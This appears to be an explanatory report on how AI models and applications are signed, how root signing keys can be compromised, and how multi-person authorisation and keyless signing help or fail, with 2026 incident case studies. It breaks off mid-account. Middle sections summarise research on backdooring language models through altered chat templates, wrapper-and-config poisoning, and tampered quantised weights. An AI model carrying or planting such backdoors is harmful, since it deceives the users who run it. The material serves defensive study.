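# Compromise of the root signing key in AI release pipelines, and multi-person authorisation as a means of containing it

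## How AI releases are signed, and what the root key does

AI developers digitally sign some of the models and most of the applications they release. A signature is a short piece of data that lets anyone who downloads a file check which organisation issued it and whether its contents have changed since. The practice comes from ordinary software, where operating systems and package managers have relied on it for decades. Developers began signing model files on any scale only in 2025.

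Signing happens near the end of the release pipeline, the steps and systems that turn a trained model or source code into a published file. Users' checks on that file depend on a few long-lived secrets called root keys, and anyone who controls a root key can make any file pass as a genuine release. One way to limit that danger is multi-person authorisation, a rule that several named people must approve each signature.

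### Hashes, keys and signatures

A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash or digest. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits whether the input is a one-line configuration file or 100 gigabytes of model weights. According to *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), a paper on checking models as they load, a secure hash function must make it difficult to find two inputs with the same digest, and difficult to work back from a digest to an input that produces it. Someone who alters a single weight therefore changes the digest, and has no practical way to make an altered file with the original digest.

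Signing adds a pair of keys to the hash. The signer generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it gives to everyone. If H(m) is the hash of a message m, the signer computes

s = Sign(private key, H(m))

and anyone can then run

Verify(public key, H(m), s)

which returns yes or no. Producing an s that passes is infeasible without the private key. The calculation takes no account of who used the key, or why.

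### From the root key to the release key

The verifier, the software that runs this check on the user's side, needs the right public key. Fetching the key from the same place as the file adds little security, because an attacker who can replace the file can probably replace the key too. Certificates solve most of this problem. A certificate is a signed document in which the issuer states that a public key belongs to a particular name, for specified uses and a set period. A verifier that trusts the issuer can accept a public key it has never seen before.

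Certificates can form a chain, usually with three levels. The root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, which signs a certificate for a release key, which signs the individual releases. The verifier needs only the root's public key in advance, and this normally comes with the operating system or is installed by an administrator. The other certificates can come with the download, from any source, because the verifier checks each one against the key above it.

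The levels exist because keys in frequent use are hard to protect. An organisation may have to use a release key every day, often on an automated build system with a network connection. It uses the root key only when it needs a new intermediate key, perhaps once in several years, so the root key can stay offline the rest of the time. If someone steals a release key, the organisation can certify another and revoke the old one, which means telling verifiers to stop accepting it.

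No other key certifies the root key. Verifiers accept it because someone installed it in them beforehand. An attacker who controls the root key can certify their own intermediate key, use that to certify a release key, and sign any file they like, and every check in the chain will pass.

### One release, step by step

The main public format for signing model files is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how OMS treats a model as a set of files, with a single signature over the whole set. Suppose a laboratory releases a model made of three files: the weights, the tokenizer (the table for cutting text into the units the model reads) and a configuration file. If the laboratory signs with a certificate chain, the release goes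 as follows.

1. The signing tool computes the hash of each of the three files.
2. It writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its hash.
3. It signs the manifest with the release key. This one signature protects all three files, because a change to any file no longer matches the hash in the manifest.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the certificates in a separate fourth file, and leaves the model files as they were.
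5. The user downloads all four files. The verifier follows the certificates from the root, which the user supplies, down to the release key.
6. The verifier checks the signature on the manifest with the release key's public half.
7. It hashes the three model files again and compares the results with the manifest. Any difference makes the check fail.

The last steps follow the order in Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the open-source tool that implements the format. The fourth file nests three older formats. An in-toto statement lists the hashes, an envelope around it adds the signature, and an outer bundle adds the material a verifier needs to check the signature.

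In *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), Red Hat signed a copy of IBM's granite-3.2-2b-instruct model and verified it successfully. When Red Hat deleted the configuration file and tried again, verification failed with a signature mismatch, although the weights were unchanged. Red Hat explains that the format doesn't sign each file separately because a user or an attacker could then combine validly signed files that were never meant to work together.

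OMS lets the signer choose the keys. Maruseac and colleagues list four arrangements, which differ in what the verifier must have beforehand and in which key has final authority.

| Arrangement | What the verifier needs in advance | Which key acts as the root |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare key | The signer's public key | The release key itself |
| Self-signed certificate | That certificate | The release key itself |
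| Certificate from a company's own or a public authority | The authority's root certificate | The authority's root key |
| Sigstore | Sigstore's root certificates and the identity of the expected signer | The root key of Sigstore's certificate authority |

With a bare key or a self-signed certificate there is no chain, so the key that signs every release is also the key that verifiers trust in advance, and losing it is as bad as losing a root key. The model-signing tool can also use a private key held in a separate hardware device, but this doesn't change what the key can do.

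Sigstore is a set of free signing services. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (Kalu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with older tools that leave each signer to look after a long-lived key. A Sigstore signer logs in through an identity provider such as GitHub or Google and receives a short-lived token. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties a new public key to that identity. The signer then signs with the matching private key, and Rekor, a public, append-only transparency log, records the event.

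Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the certificate as lasting about long enough to sign one model. Users can still check the signature years later because the model comes with the proof from the log. Google, which helped build Sigstore, recommends it as the default for models, arguing that the average developer does not want to manage keys or replace them after a compromise.

This is usually called "keyless" signing, which is slightly misleading. The developer has no long-lived key to lose, but verifiers accept Fulcio's certificates only because they already trust Sigstore's own root. An organisation that runs a private copy of Sigstore has to give its users a configuration file containing a different root. The root key is therefore held by the operator of the service instead of the developer, and many developers' releases depend on one such key. Anyone who controls a developer's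 login account can also obtain a certificate in that developer's name.

### Who signs models, and who checks

The clearest case of routine signing is NGC, the catalogue through which the chip maker NVIDIA distributes models. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes there since March 2025, using the OMS format, and NGC was the first major model hub to offer signatures. NVIDIA signs each model just before publication. The catalogue shows a "Signed" badge, which NVIDIA illustrates with a listing of Llama 3.1, a model that Meta trained. Under the procedure NVIDIA describes, the signature on such a listing would identify NVIDIA as the publisher of the files, but would not show that Meta had vouched for anything.

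To check a model from NGC, a user following the instructions installs the model-signing tool, downloads the model and its signature, fetches NVIDIA's certificate from NVIDIA's own catalogue service, and runs a command. An attacker who controlled that service could supply a false model with a matching false certificate. The check is much stronger if the user obtained the certificate earlier and kept it. NVIDIA also sensibly recommends checking the hash of the model-signing tool before relying on it, since a tampered tool can approve anything.

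IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore and tells users the exact signer identity to expect, an IBM email address authenticated by IBM's own login service. IBM calls the feature experimental and warns of breaking changes. Here too, users have to verify the signature manually.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, signs each model during upload under the uploader's identity, then verifies the signature itself and displays the result. Users can repeat the check, but those who rely on the displayed status are trusting the site. If the site were compromised, it could show the same status on a false file.

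The limited evidence available suggests that the most widely used hubs and loaders (programs that read model files into memory) don't verify signatures by default. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) lists the scans that Hugging Face, the largest hub for open models, applies to uploads. These scans look for known malware, unsafe file formats and vulnerable binaries, but none checks who published the file. In October 2025 Gan and Ghodsi described existing machine-learning systems as lacking any authenticity verification, which is too strong given NGC but probably fair for the typical user. There seems to be no public documentation of a mainstream loader, such as Hugging Face's Transformers, vLLM or Ollama, that refuses unsigned models by default.

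Part of the reason may be the time hashing takes. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, a model of 1.6 billion parameters and tiny by current standards, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 34 seconds to save it to disk. Their own system hashes on the graphics processor and ran up to 269 times faster for models. But speed can't be the whole obstacle, because a verifier also needs to know whose signature to expect. The documentation of the model-signing tool states that verification has "no sensible defaults" because somebody has to decide which signers to trust. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), by the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group that is extending the format, likewise leaves model consumers to decide which trust policies to enforce.

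Signing a model is separate from signing the software around it, which includes the chat application on a user's laptop, the libraries that load models and the code that serves them to customers. Windows and macOS automatically check the signatures of many applications, and phones generally refuse to install unsigned ones. Libraries can be signed too. ONNX, a project that maintains a common format for exchanging models, publishes its Python packages with Sigstore attestations. A user who checks one can confirm that the project's own build system produced the package and that nobody has changed it since. The attestation does not cover model files in the ONNX format.

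Most documented signing incidents involve applications and serving code, where signatures are long established, common and often enforced. Model signing is newer, and an attacker who wants to distribute a false model today can usually leave the signature out instead of stealing a key.

### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature on a model shows that a particular key signed the manifest (origin) and that the files still match it (integrity). It does not show whether the files were altered before signing. Google's case for signing models depends on the assumption that the training infrastructure is "trustworthy and not compromised". If someone alters the weights after training but before signing, the release key will sign the altered weights and every user's check will succeed. Signing during training, as Google proposes, leaves less opportunity for this than signing just before publication.

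A signature does not show that a model is safe. Signing does not test what the model learned or how it behaves, so a developer can sign a harmful model as easily as a harmless one.

A user may also run a file that nobody signed. This happens routinely with quantised models, which store each weight in fewer bits, typically four instead of sixteen, so that they fit on smaller machines. The original developer usually publishes the full-precision weights, and other people make and publish the quantised versions, most often in a single-file format called GGUF.

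Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, set out what such a conversion involves. They write the quantised file as

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

where T is the conversion, W the full-precision weights, θ the recipe that assigns a number format to each part of the model, C the calibration data that guides the rounding, M the tokenizer and other parts that aren't weights, and E the environment, which includes the version of the conversion program, the compiler and the type of processor. A signature on W fixes one of these inputs. To check Q against W, an outsider has to repeat the conversion and get the same bytes, and for that the publisher must disclose the rest.

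Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, leaving out two that contained no weight file. For each, they checked whether an outsider could obtain the source weights and calibration data, and whether the publisher had recorded the program version and build environment. None of the 198 repositories met all the conditions.

The zero result measures disclosure, and many of the files may well be reproducible. GGUF has no field for the build environment, so no file could have passed that part of the test on its metadata alone, and none of the accompanying descriptions supplied the missing information. On the looser of two counting rules, the source weights and calibration data were obtainable for 148 of the 198. Liu and Tsai also tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories, and succeeded with only one using the published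 descriptions alone. After they added the exact recipe and a compiler setting that affects how the processor rounds, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on a standard x86 machine. The eighth, made with an older version of the program, never matched. The sample was small and all four repositories came from one publisher, so the success rate may not apply more widely.

Liu and Tsai think it matters if honest rebuilds differ by even a few bytes, because tampering can hide among the differences. They estimated that an attacker could make about two million small, evenly spread changes to a model of 1.5 billion parameters, just under 0.2% of the quantised weights they studied, before the changes stood out from ordinary variation between machines. A more careful attack needed far fewer changes. By editing the stored values for a single word, they made the model complete "the opposite of hot is"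 with "hot", and none of their three statistical tests detected the edit. The same method worked on a second prompt and failed on a third.

Liu and Tsai argue that a signature from whoever makes the quantised file would prove who made Q but not that Q is a faithful conversion of W, since a dishonest converter can sign a tampered file. That seems right, though the signature would still be an improvement because it would tie the file to a name, which most users of these files currently don't have. Even a perfect rebuild would miss some harmful files. Earlier research had shown that a publisher can prepare full-precision weights that behave normally but turn harmful once someone quantises them honestly, in which case both the signature and the rebuild would check out.

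A model's output also depends on more than its weights. Fogel and colleagues studied chat templates, small programs inside GGUF files that arrange a conversation into the form the model expects. They changed only the template, making it insert hidden instructions when a trigger phrase appeared, and uploaded the altered models to Hugging Face, where the scans did not flag them. People redistribute GGUF files without signatures, so downloaders could not detect the change cryptographically.

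Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested the related case of a signature that covers the weights but not the files around them. They paired a wrapper, the script that builds the prompt and formats the reply, with a configuration file. The wrapper changed the model's output only when a hidden marker inside it and a hash of its own text both matched values in the configuration file, so either file looked harmless by itself. This mechanism worked as designed across fifteen language and vision-language models. For the five models in the main evaluation, the altered output appeared in 91% to 100% of cases with no defence, and in 75% to 82% when only the weights were signed.

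There is no good reason to credit signing with that drop, because a signature that doesn't cover the wrapper has no obvious way to interfere with it, and Arif and colleagues attribute the shortfalls to how the output was displayed, parsed or filtered. The attack is also less practical than it looks from the percentages, because the switch needs a secret key on the machine where the wrapper runs, and an outside attacker would have to get it there. The alterations themselves were harmless, such as a visible banner.

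A signature over the whole bundle, including the wrapper and configuration, blocks the attack because the verifier rejects the changed files before anything runs. An OMS manifest extends this protection to every file the signer lists, but it can't protect a wrapper that the user downloads separately from another source.

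## What it means for a root key to be compromised

A key is compromised when someone unauthorised can obtain signatures that verifiers accept as the key's, even without a copy of the key. With a root key, an attacker needs only one signature, on a certificate for their own intermediate key. They can then sign with that intermediate key until the certificate expires or verifiers stop accepting it. A few minutes of access to a root key can therefore do more harm than weeks of access to a release key.

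### Four forms of compromise

An attacker can copy the key, for instance from a backup or from the memory of the machine that uses it, and then sign on their own equipment as often as they like. The owner's signing records will not include these signatures, because the owner's equipment did not make them.

An attacker can also make the signing system use the key without stealing it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* describes a September 2026 attack on dforge-mcp, a package that lets AI models call outside tools and is published on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. Someone used the maintainer's account for 105 minutes, changed the release workflow so that it would publish unattended, and released a version containing a hidden loader for a remote shell. The project's usual build service produced this version, so it came with valid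 provenance, a signed record of a package's source and build system. The attacker needed only the maintainer's access. CloudSEK, the security firm that investigated, found that the attack did not exploit any flaw in GitHub or npm.

A dishonest insider, or an honest one acting under threat, can misuse the signing system without breaking in. Investigators then have no intrusion to find, and the insider may know how colleagues review the logs.

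The remaining possibility is that an attacker computes the private key from the matching public key, which everyone has. This can happen when the owner generated the key badly. A private key starts as a random number, and if a fault in the generator leaves only a million possible values, an attacker can generate all million key pairs and pick the one with the same public key. It can also happen when someone finds a fast way to solve the mathematical problem the signature algorithm depends on.

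Multi-person authorisation and hardware security modules (HSMs), which are tamper-resistant devices that hold keys and sign internally, each help with only some of these forms of compromise.

| Form | Effect of an HSM | Effect of multi-person authorisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copied key | Makes copying much harder | Strong if the key exists only as separate shares; none if it is only an approval rule, because the attacker signs elsewhere |
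| Signing system used without copying the key | Little, because the device signs what an authorised caller submits | Strong if the approvers can tell what they are approving |
| Dishonest or coerced insider | Makes it hard for the insider to leave with the key | Strong against anyone who controls fewer than m approvers |
| Key computed from its public half | None once the computation is feasible | None if all the keys share the weakness |

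In the bottom row, the attacker works from the public key and so never touches the device or approaches the approvers. Even a threshold signature, which several holders of key shares produce together, verifies against one ordinary public key. The matching private key exists mathematically although nobody has ever assembled it, and an attacker who computes it does not need the shares. Requiring m separate signatures from independently generated keys would help if only one of the keys were weak, but not if the algorithm behind all of them failed. A good HSM makes a badly generated key less likely, but a fault in a popular model could give weak keys to many customers.

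### Quantum computers and long-lived roots

The best-known threat of this kind is a large quantum computer. Most elliptic-curve signatures use a private number d and a public point Q = dG, where G is a fixed, publicly known point. Q is easy to compute from d, but computing d from Q is infeasible on ordinary computers. A large enough quantum computer could do it efficiently using Shor's algorithm, and could also break RSA, the other widely used family. There is no public report of anyone breaking a key of the size now in use this way.

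In *Quantum-Resistant Security for Software Updates on Low-power Networked Embedded Devices*, Banegas, Zandberg and colleagues (2021) studied how to secure updates on small connected devices. The maintainer installs a public key on each device before shipping it, and the device checks every later update against that key. The researchers point out that the key may have to last as long as the device, which can be well over a decade. Much the same is true of a root key that comes with an operating system.

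One view is that a quantum breakthrough at time T would leave signatures made before T secure and destroy the security of any made afterwards. This is right about the signatures themselves, but a verifier may not know when a signature was made. After T, an attacker can forge one and backdate it. The older signatures remain useful only if independent evidence shows they existed before T.

Hash functions are less vulnerable to quantum attack. Banegas and colleagues found few quantum attacks on SHA-2 and SHA-3, and none that made collisions drastically easier to find. An attacker with a quantum computer therefore probably couldn't make an altered file match its hash in a signed model's manifest, but could forge the signature over the list of hashes.

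The remedy is to move to algorithms designed to resist quantum attack. Banegas and colleagues tested three of them, LMS, Falcon and Dilithium, on small processors, and the US standards body NIST published a final standard based on Dilithium in 2024. If verifiers accept a new root key because the old one signed it, the owner has to make the change before T and stop verifiers from trusting the old root, because after T an attacker could also sign a replacement.

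An attacker could compromise a root key by computing the private key from the public key. *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which proposes signed rules as a way of controlling even an infinitely intelligent AI system, overlooks this threat. It argues that such a system could break the cryptography only by trying every key, which it calculates would take about 6 × 10^47 years for a 256-bit key. But the signature algorithms it lists are Ed25519, RSA-3072 and ECDSA, and in all of these the public key is mathematically related to the private key, so an attacker can do better than trying every key. For a 256-bit elliptic-curve key, the best known attack on ordinary computers takes about 2^128 steps instead of 2^256. That is still too many to be practical, but a large enough quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could find the private key in far fewer.

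### Why a verifier cannot tell

If an attacker can get signatures from the root key and uses them to release a false model, the user's verifier will accept the model. Better cryptography in the verifier would not change this.

1. The verifier computes Verify(public key, H(m), s), once for each link in a chain of certificates, and nothing else enters the calculation.
2. An attacker with signing power produces s with the same function and the same private key as the owner. In Ed25519, which involves no randomness at the time of signing, the attacker's signature on a given file would match the owner's to the last bit.
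3. A calculation that receives the same inputs returns the same answer. Any test of the signature that rejected the attacker's would also reject the owner's on the same file.

It follows that a verifier can treat the two differently only if it has information from outside the signature.

Even if the attacker's file contains something malicious, a verifier cannot determine from the contents that the key's owner would never have signed it. The verifier could check the file against a list of the releases the owner intended, but someone would have to supply that list from outside.

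Xu (2026), in *OpenAgenet / OAN Yellow Paper*, accepts this conclusion for a system that registers AI agents and tools. A service called Root signs the record of each accepted entry, while a committee or threshold process decides which organisations may run the supporting services and publishes its decisions on a blockchain. Xu writes that this governance does not make a compromised Root key or a captured governance process "cryptographically distinguishable from ...". The same applies to multi-person authorisation, because m dishonest approvers produce the same signature as m honest ones.

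A compromise can still be detected. For example, the signed record of the false dforge-mcp release remains in Sigstore's public log and identifies the attacker's commit, the source code change that the build started from. Anyone who knew which commits were genuine could have spotted it, but checking signatures alone would not have revealed it.

### Timestamps, expiry dates and short-lived keys

A date inside a signed file does not prove when the file was signed, because an attacker who holds the root key can write any date and sign it. A separate timestamping service provides better evidence. It signs a hash of the signature together with the current time, which proves that the signature existed by then, but it will do this for an attacker as readily as for the owner. Timestamps therefore become useful only once someone has discovered the compromise by other means and established when it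 began. Verifiers can then keep accepting earlier signatures and reject later ones.

An expiry date can end a compromise that nobody has noticed. If a stolen release key's certificate expires in a month, the thief can't renew it after that. Expiry protects much less when the root key is stolen, because the attacker can issue certificates with later expiry dates until the root itself expires. Owners tend to give roots long lifetimes because replacing one means changing every verifier.

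Short-lived keys and login tokens give a thief less time, but publishing takes very little. The Hacker News' *npm's Update to Harden Their Supply Chain, and Points to Consider* (2026) says that npm's interactive login tokens typically last two hours and that uploading malware takes minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets* reports that on 1 June 2026 an attacker published malicious versions of 32 Red Hat packages on npm within 72 seconds. The attacker used short-lived tokens that GitHub had issued to a build workflow. According to BoostSecurity Labs' *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, the workflow was a fake that someone had added through a compromised maintainer account, and the packages still carried valid provenance.

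Attackers have also stolen a token during a legitimate build. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for build records, describes such an attack on TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries. The attacker planted code in a store of files that the release job would later load. When the job ran, the code read the identity token from the machine's memory and published directly to npm, bypassing the maintainers' release conditions.

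Short-lived credentials make an attacker come back for each new release, which gives the owner more chances to notice, but they do not restrain someone who controls the authority that issues them.

### Does keyless signing remove the root?

This last point is the main difficulty with the claim that "keyless" signing eliminates root-key compromise. Keyless signing, as in Sigstore, replaces the developer's long-lived key with a login. npm offers a version called Trusted Publishing. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) promised "cryptographic proof of its source and build environment" for every package published this way. OIDC, or OpenID Connect, is the login standard that Trusted Publishing uses. In February 2026 The Hacker News called it very hard to compromise and expected universal use to remove nearly all of npm's supply-chain problems. The attacks on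 TanStack and Red Hat came within four months.

Those attacks show that someone inside the build pipeline can use keyless signing just as the owner can. The developer newsletter Adventures in Nodeland similarly complains that trusted publishing checks who published a package but not whether they meant to. Still, an intruder in the pipeline could have misused an ordinary signing key too. A flaw that became widely known in October 2026 is a better test of keyless signing, because exploiting it required no intrusion.

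Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) explains how the flaw worked. Under Trusted Publishing, a maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and workflow file may publish a package. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed identity token, and npm exchanges it for a publishing credential that expires within minutes. npm had recorded the repository by its name, in the form owner/repository. GitHub also gives each repository a permanent number and includes it in the token, but npm did not check it.

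If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, its old name could become free. Anyone could then create a repository with that name, add a workflow file with the expected filename, and receive a credential for a package they didn't own. Researchers at Bloom Security carried out the whole attack on their own package. They counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million combined downloads a month. GitHub withholds the names of some heavily copied repositories, but Bloom says its count excludes names nobody could claim.

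A package hijacked in this way would also carry valid provenance naming the attacker's repository. Help Net Security advises users to check that this is the repository the project is supposed to come from. That check would not help users who remember only the project's old address, because the attacker's repository would be using it.

The two main reports differ on how far the flaw extended. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) limits it to repositories that had not yet published a version of the package, since npm relied on the permanent number after the first successful release. Help Net Security mentions no such limit and notes that GitHub has not said whether it bound older configurations retroactively. Under the change GitHub announced on 2 October, a new configuration expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer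 publishes with it. Nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw.

The underlying problem was already known. GitHub (2026) had explained in April that the new owner of a recycled name could obtain tokens with the same identity as the old owner, and it began adding permanent numbers to the identity field for new repositories. BoostSecurity Labs traces the first disclosure to February 2025, five months before npm made Trusted Publishing generally available. BoostSecurity Labs' *Sleeper Squats* shows that the first version of GitHub's fix could be exploited. The new format joined name and number with a hyphen, giving identities such as octocat-123456, so an attacker could register an organisation with exactly that name under the old format and wait for the real octocat to switch to the new one. GitHub withdrew the format and later replaced the hyphen with an @ sign.

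In this case, the link between a name and the party entitled to use it failed, so nobody needed to steal a private key. Keyless signing had introduced a new way to lose control of releases, because a conventional signing key doesn't change hands when its owner renames a repository.

The flaw let an attacker take over only packages whose old repository names were free, one at a time, so it did not give anyone control of a root. Someone who controlled the key GitHub uses to sign identity tokens could impersonate any repository on GitHub, and someone who controlled the certificate authority's root could certify any identity. Keyless signing therefore still relies on a root, held by the certificate authority, and gives the identity provider a comparable power to approve releases. This is very likely an improvement for a small developer, because the operators of these services can guard keys better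 than one person can. The benefit is less clear for a large AI laboratory that already has HSMs and the staff to run them.

### How recent designs treat the threat

Four recent designs for AI systems depend on signing keys that everything else trusts. They cover identities, tool calls or commands rather than the signing of model files, but they face the same problem of key compromise and describe it quite differently.

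Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines*, sign each request that a language model makes to an outside tool. They assume that the attacker cannot extract the signing key from an HSM, and put insiders and HSM-level extraction "outside the current scope". From this they derive a limit on the attacker's chance of success:

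P(attack) ≤ 2^(−λ) + ε/T + 2^(−κ)

Here λ and κ measure the strength of the signature and the hash, T is the period for which a request stays valid, and ε is the uncertainty in timing. The first term is the chance of forging a signature without the key. An attacker who can use the key can produce a valid signature with probability 1, so the limit is meaningless in that case. Jamshidi and colleagues don't claim that it covers such an attacker, and they name threshold signing among the extra measures that stronger attacks would require.

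Wang and colleagues make a similar assumption but state it more boldly. Their signers keep private keys in the chips of USB devices, and Wang and colleagues describe key leakage as "technically completely blocked" provided that nobody attacks the hardware. They also say that the chip prevents misuse of the key, but this does not follow from its design, because the chip signs the hash it receives and cannot check what the hash represents. Preventing misuse depends on the offline signing terminal and the person who holds the device. That person is outside the threat model, which covers attacks by AI through software and networks. Wang and colleagues do offer approval by m of n people as an optional addition.

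Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, describe a system that checks that each action by an AI agent traces back to an authorised grant. They write that compromise of a root key "defeats the guarantees rooted in that key". A compromised key for one stage of the pipeline is less dangerous, because other checks still apply to what it signs. The system allowed no harmful action in 2,560 simulated attacks, but these tests are no evidence about root compromise, since the attacker in their model can take over only components other than the root. The prototype does not include key rotation, approval by a quorum or hardware protection of roots.

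Xu also says what happens when the assumption fails. The guarantees of all four designs depend on control of the trusted keys. The phrase "completely blocked" is the most likely to mislead, because it presents an assumption about the attacker as a result of the design. None of the four tests what happens after an attacker gains control of a root.

### How long the damage lasts

In discussions of root keys, "long-term" can mean that verifiers trust a key for years or that a compromise goes unnoticed for months. Either can happen without the other. An attacker might misuse a twenty-year root for an hour before its owner finds out, or spend months inside a system that issues a new key for every release. The combination is worst, because a key trusted for years will not expire soon enough to cut the compromise short.

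A simple model of the damage is

D = r × (t₁ + t₂)

where r is the number of malicious releases that verifiers accept per day, counting each installation separately, t₁ is the number of days until someone detects the compromise, and t₂ is the number of further days until verifiers stop trusting the key.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that users install 500 malicious copies a day, detection takes 90 days and distrust takes another 30. Then D = 500 × 120 = 60,000 installations. Cutting detection to 10 days reduces D to 20,000, while cutting distrust to 3 days instead reduces it only to 46,500. If the root covers ten products of this size and the attacker targets them all, r rises to 5,000 and D, with the original detection and distrust times, rises to 600,000.

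The documented cases suggest that the times can vary widely. The malicious version of dforge-mcp was the latest version for less than 36 minutes. Bloom reported the npm flaw to GitHub on 6 June 2026, and GitHub announced its change 118 days later. The npm flaw was a known weakness rather than a known compromise, but it shows how long a gap can stay open after the responsible company learns of it.

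The model simplifies by giving every installation the same weight, although an attacker targeting one laboratory may need only one of them. It also treats all verifiers as if they stopped accepting the key on the same day. If they stop at a steady rate over the period, t₂/2 is a better figure than t₂. Some machines never receive the update that removes the old root, and for those t₂ lasts as long as the machine stays in use.

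## How signing keys and signing power have been lost

Five incidents made public in 2026 show how an organisation can lose control of what it signs or publishes. Two happened at OpenAI, two at the certificate authorities DigiCert and eMudhra, and one at LiteLLM, which makes software that connects applications to AI models. None of the OpenAI, DigiCert or eMudhra cases is a proven theft of a root key. All five incidents involve ordinary software or website certificates rather than keys that sign model files.

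| Incident | What attackers could have used | Who found it | How long it lasted | Misuse seen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Axios | Release key for Mac applications | OpenAI | 38 days from exposure to planned revocation | None |
| OpenAI, TanStack | Release keys for Mac, Windows, iOS and Android applications | OpenAI | 30 days from disclosure to planned revocation | None |
| DigiCert | Power to collect certificates in customers' names | DigiCert, then an outside researcher | 12 days from first infection to discovery of the second infected machine | Signed malware |
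| eMudhra | Eight intermediate keys | An outside researcher | 535 days from key generation to report | None proven |
| LiteLLM | Power to publish releases | An outside researcher | 147 days from leaked credential to malicious release | Malicious release |

### OpenAI's application keys

Mac developers' certificates trace back to Apple's root key, so the keys OpenAI uses to sign its Mac applications are release keys. macOS also checks for notarisation. The developer sends each finished application to Apple, which scans it for malware and records its approval. By default, macOS blocks downloaded software that Apple has not notarised.

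On 31 March 2026, an automated signing workflow at OpenAI downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a JavaScript library for making web requests. Axios is downloaded more than 100 million times a week, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*. The attackers had taken over the npm account of one of Axios's lead maintainers, and security experts have linked them to North Korea. The malicious versions stayed online for three hours, according to CPO Magazine.

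OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) says the workflow had access to the signing certificate and notarisation material for ChatGPT Desktop, Codex, Codex CLI and the Atlas browser. OpenAI blames a configuration error. The workflow identified a component by a floating tag, a label that can be moved to different code, instead of by the hash of one exact version. It also set no minimum age for new packages, and even a one-day minimum would have kept out the compromised package, which was online for three hours.

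OpenAI concluded that the malicious code probably did not get the certificate, based on when the code ran and when the job loaded the certificate. It published no timings, so outsiders can't check this. It still treated the certificate as compromised, hired a forensics firm and released new builds signed with a new certificate.

OpenAI announced all this on 10 April but set the certificate's revocation for 8 May. It said it was waiting because revocation could make macOS block new downloads and first launches of genuine applications signed with the old certificate. It also said it had stopped new notarisations under that certificate, so macOS would by default block a fake application signed with it. OpenAI promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it found misuse.

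The delay seems reasonable, although a user can override the block. OpenAI wanted to avoid the kind of disruption described in *Apple trashed CODEX this morning*, a post on Apple's developer forum reporting that macOS had put Codex in the bin. An Apple engineer replied with a link to OpenAI's notice. But OpenAI could reasonably wait only because Apple's notarisation provided a second check. Signed model files have no equivalent, so a laboratory that lost control of its model-signing key would have less reason to leave the old key valid for a month.

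OpenAI also reviewed every notarisation made with the exposed material and found only the ones it expected. This is better evidence than OpenAI's own signing logs would be, because a thief who signed on another machine would still have had to submit the application to Apple for notarisation. The review could not reveal a fake that nobody submitted, or show whether anyone had copied the key.

On 13 May, five days after the planned revocation, OpenAI disclosed another exposure. An attacker had published malicious packages of the TanStack libraries through the project's own release job, and the malware had reached two OpenAI employees' devices. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), someone used the malware to enter a small group of internal source-code repositories and take "limited credential material".

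Those repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's products. A certificate is public and harmless by itself, but OpenAI also told users that its signing keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android "were impacted", which suggests that the repositories held the private keys too. OpenAI did not say whether the private keys were among the material taken. It replaced the certificates and scheduled the Mac certificate to be revoked on 12 June, for the same reasons as before.

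The version numbers in the two notices suggest that this Mac certificate was the one OpenAI had introduced in April. ChatGPT Desktop 1.2026.051 was the first version signed with the April certificate, and 1.2026.118 was the last signed with the certificate due for revocation in June. If so, OpenAI had to replace the new certificate after about a month. It had changed the key before it finished securing the places where it kept keys. OpenAI had started adding protections after the Axios attack, including a minimum age for packages, but the two employees' devices did not have them yet.

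OpenAI found no malicious software signed with any of its certificates. It again checked the notarisation records, which is reassuring for the Mac applications. Windows has no equivalent process, so OpenAI had no comparable outside record of what anyone might have signed with its Windows key.

### DigiCert: real certificates for an attacker

A certificate authority's power is to decide whose key to certify. On 2 April 2026 an attacker used DigiCert's customer chat to send its support staff a file disguised as a screenshot. Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file*, which draws on the company's incident report, says DigiCert blocked several attempts before the attacker got into two support machines.

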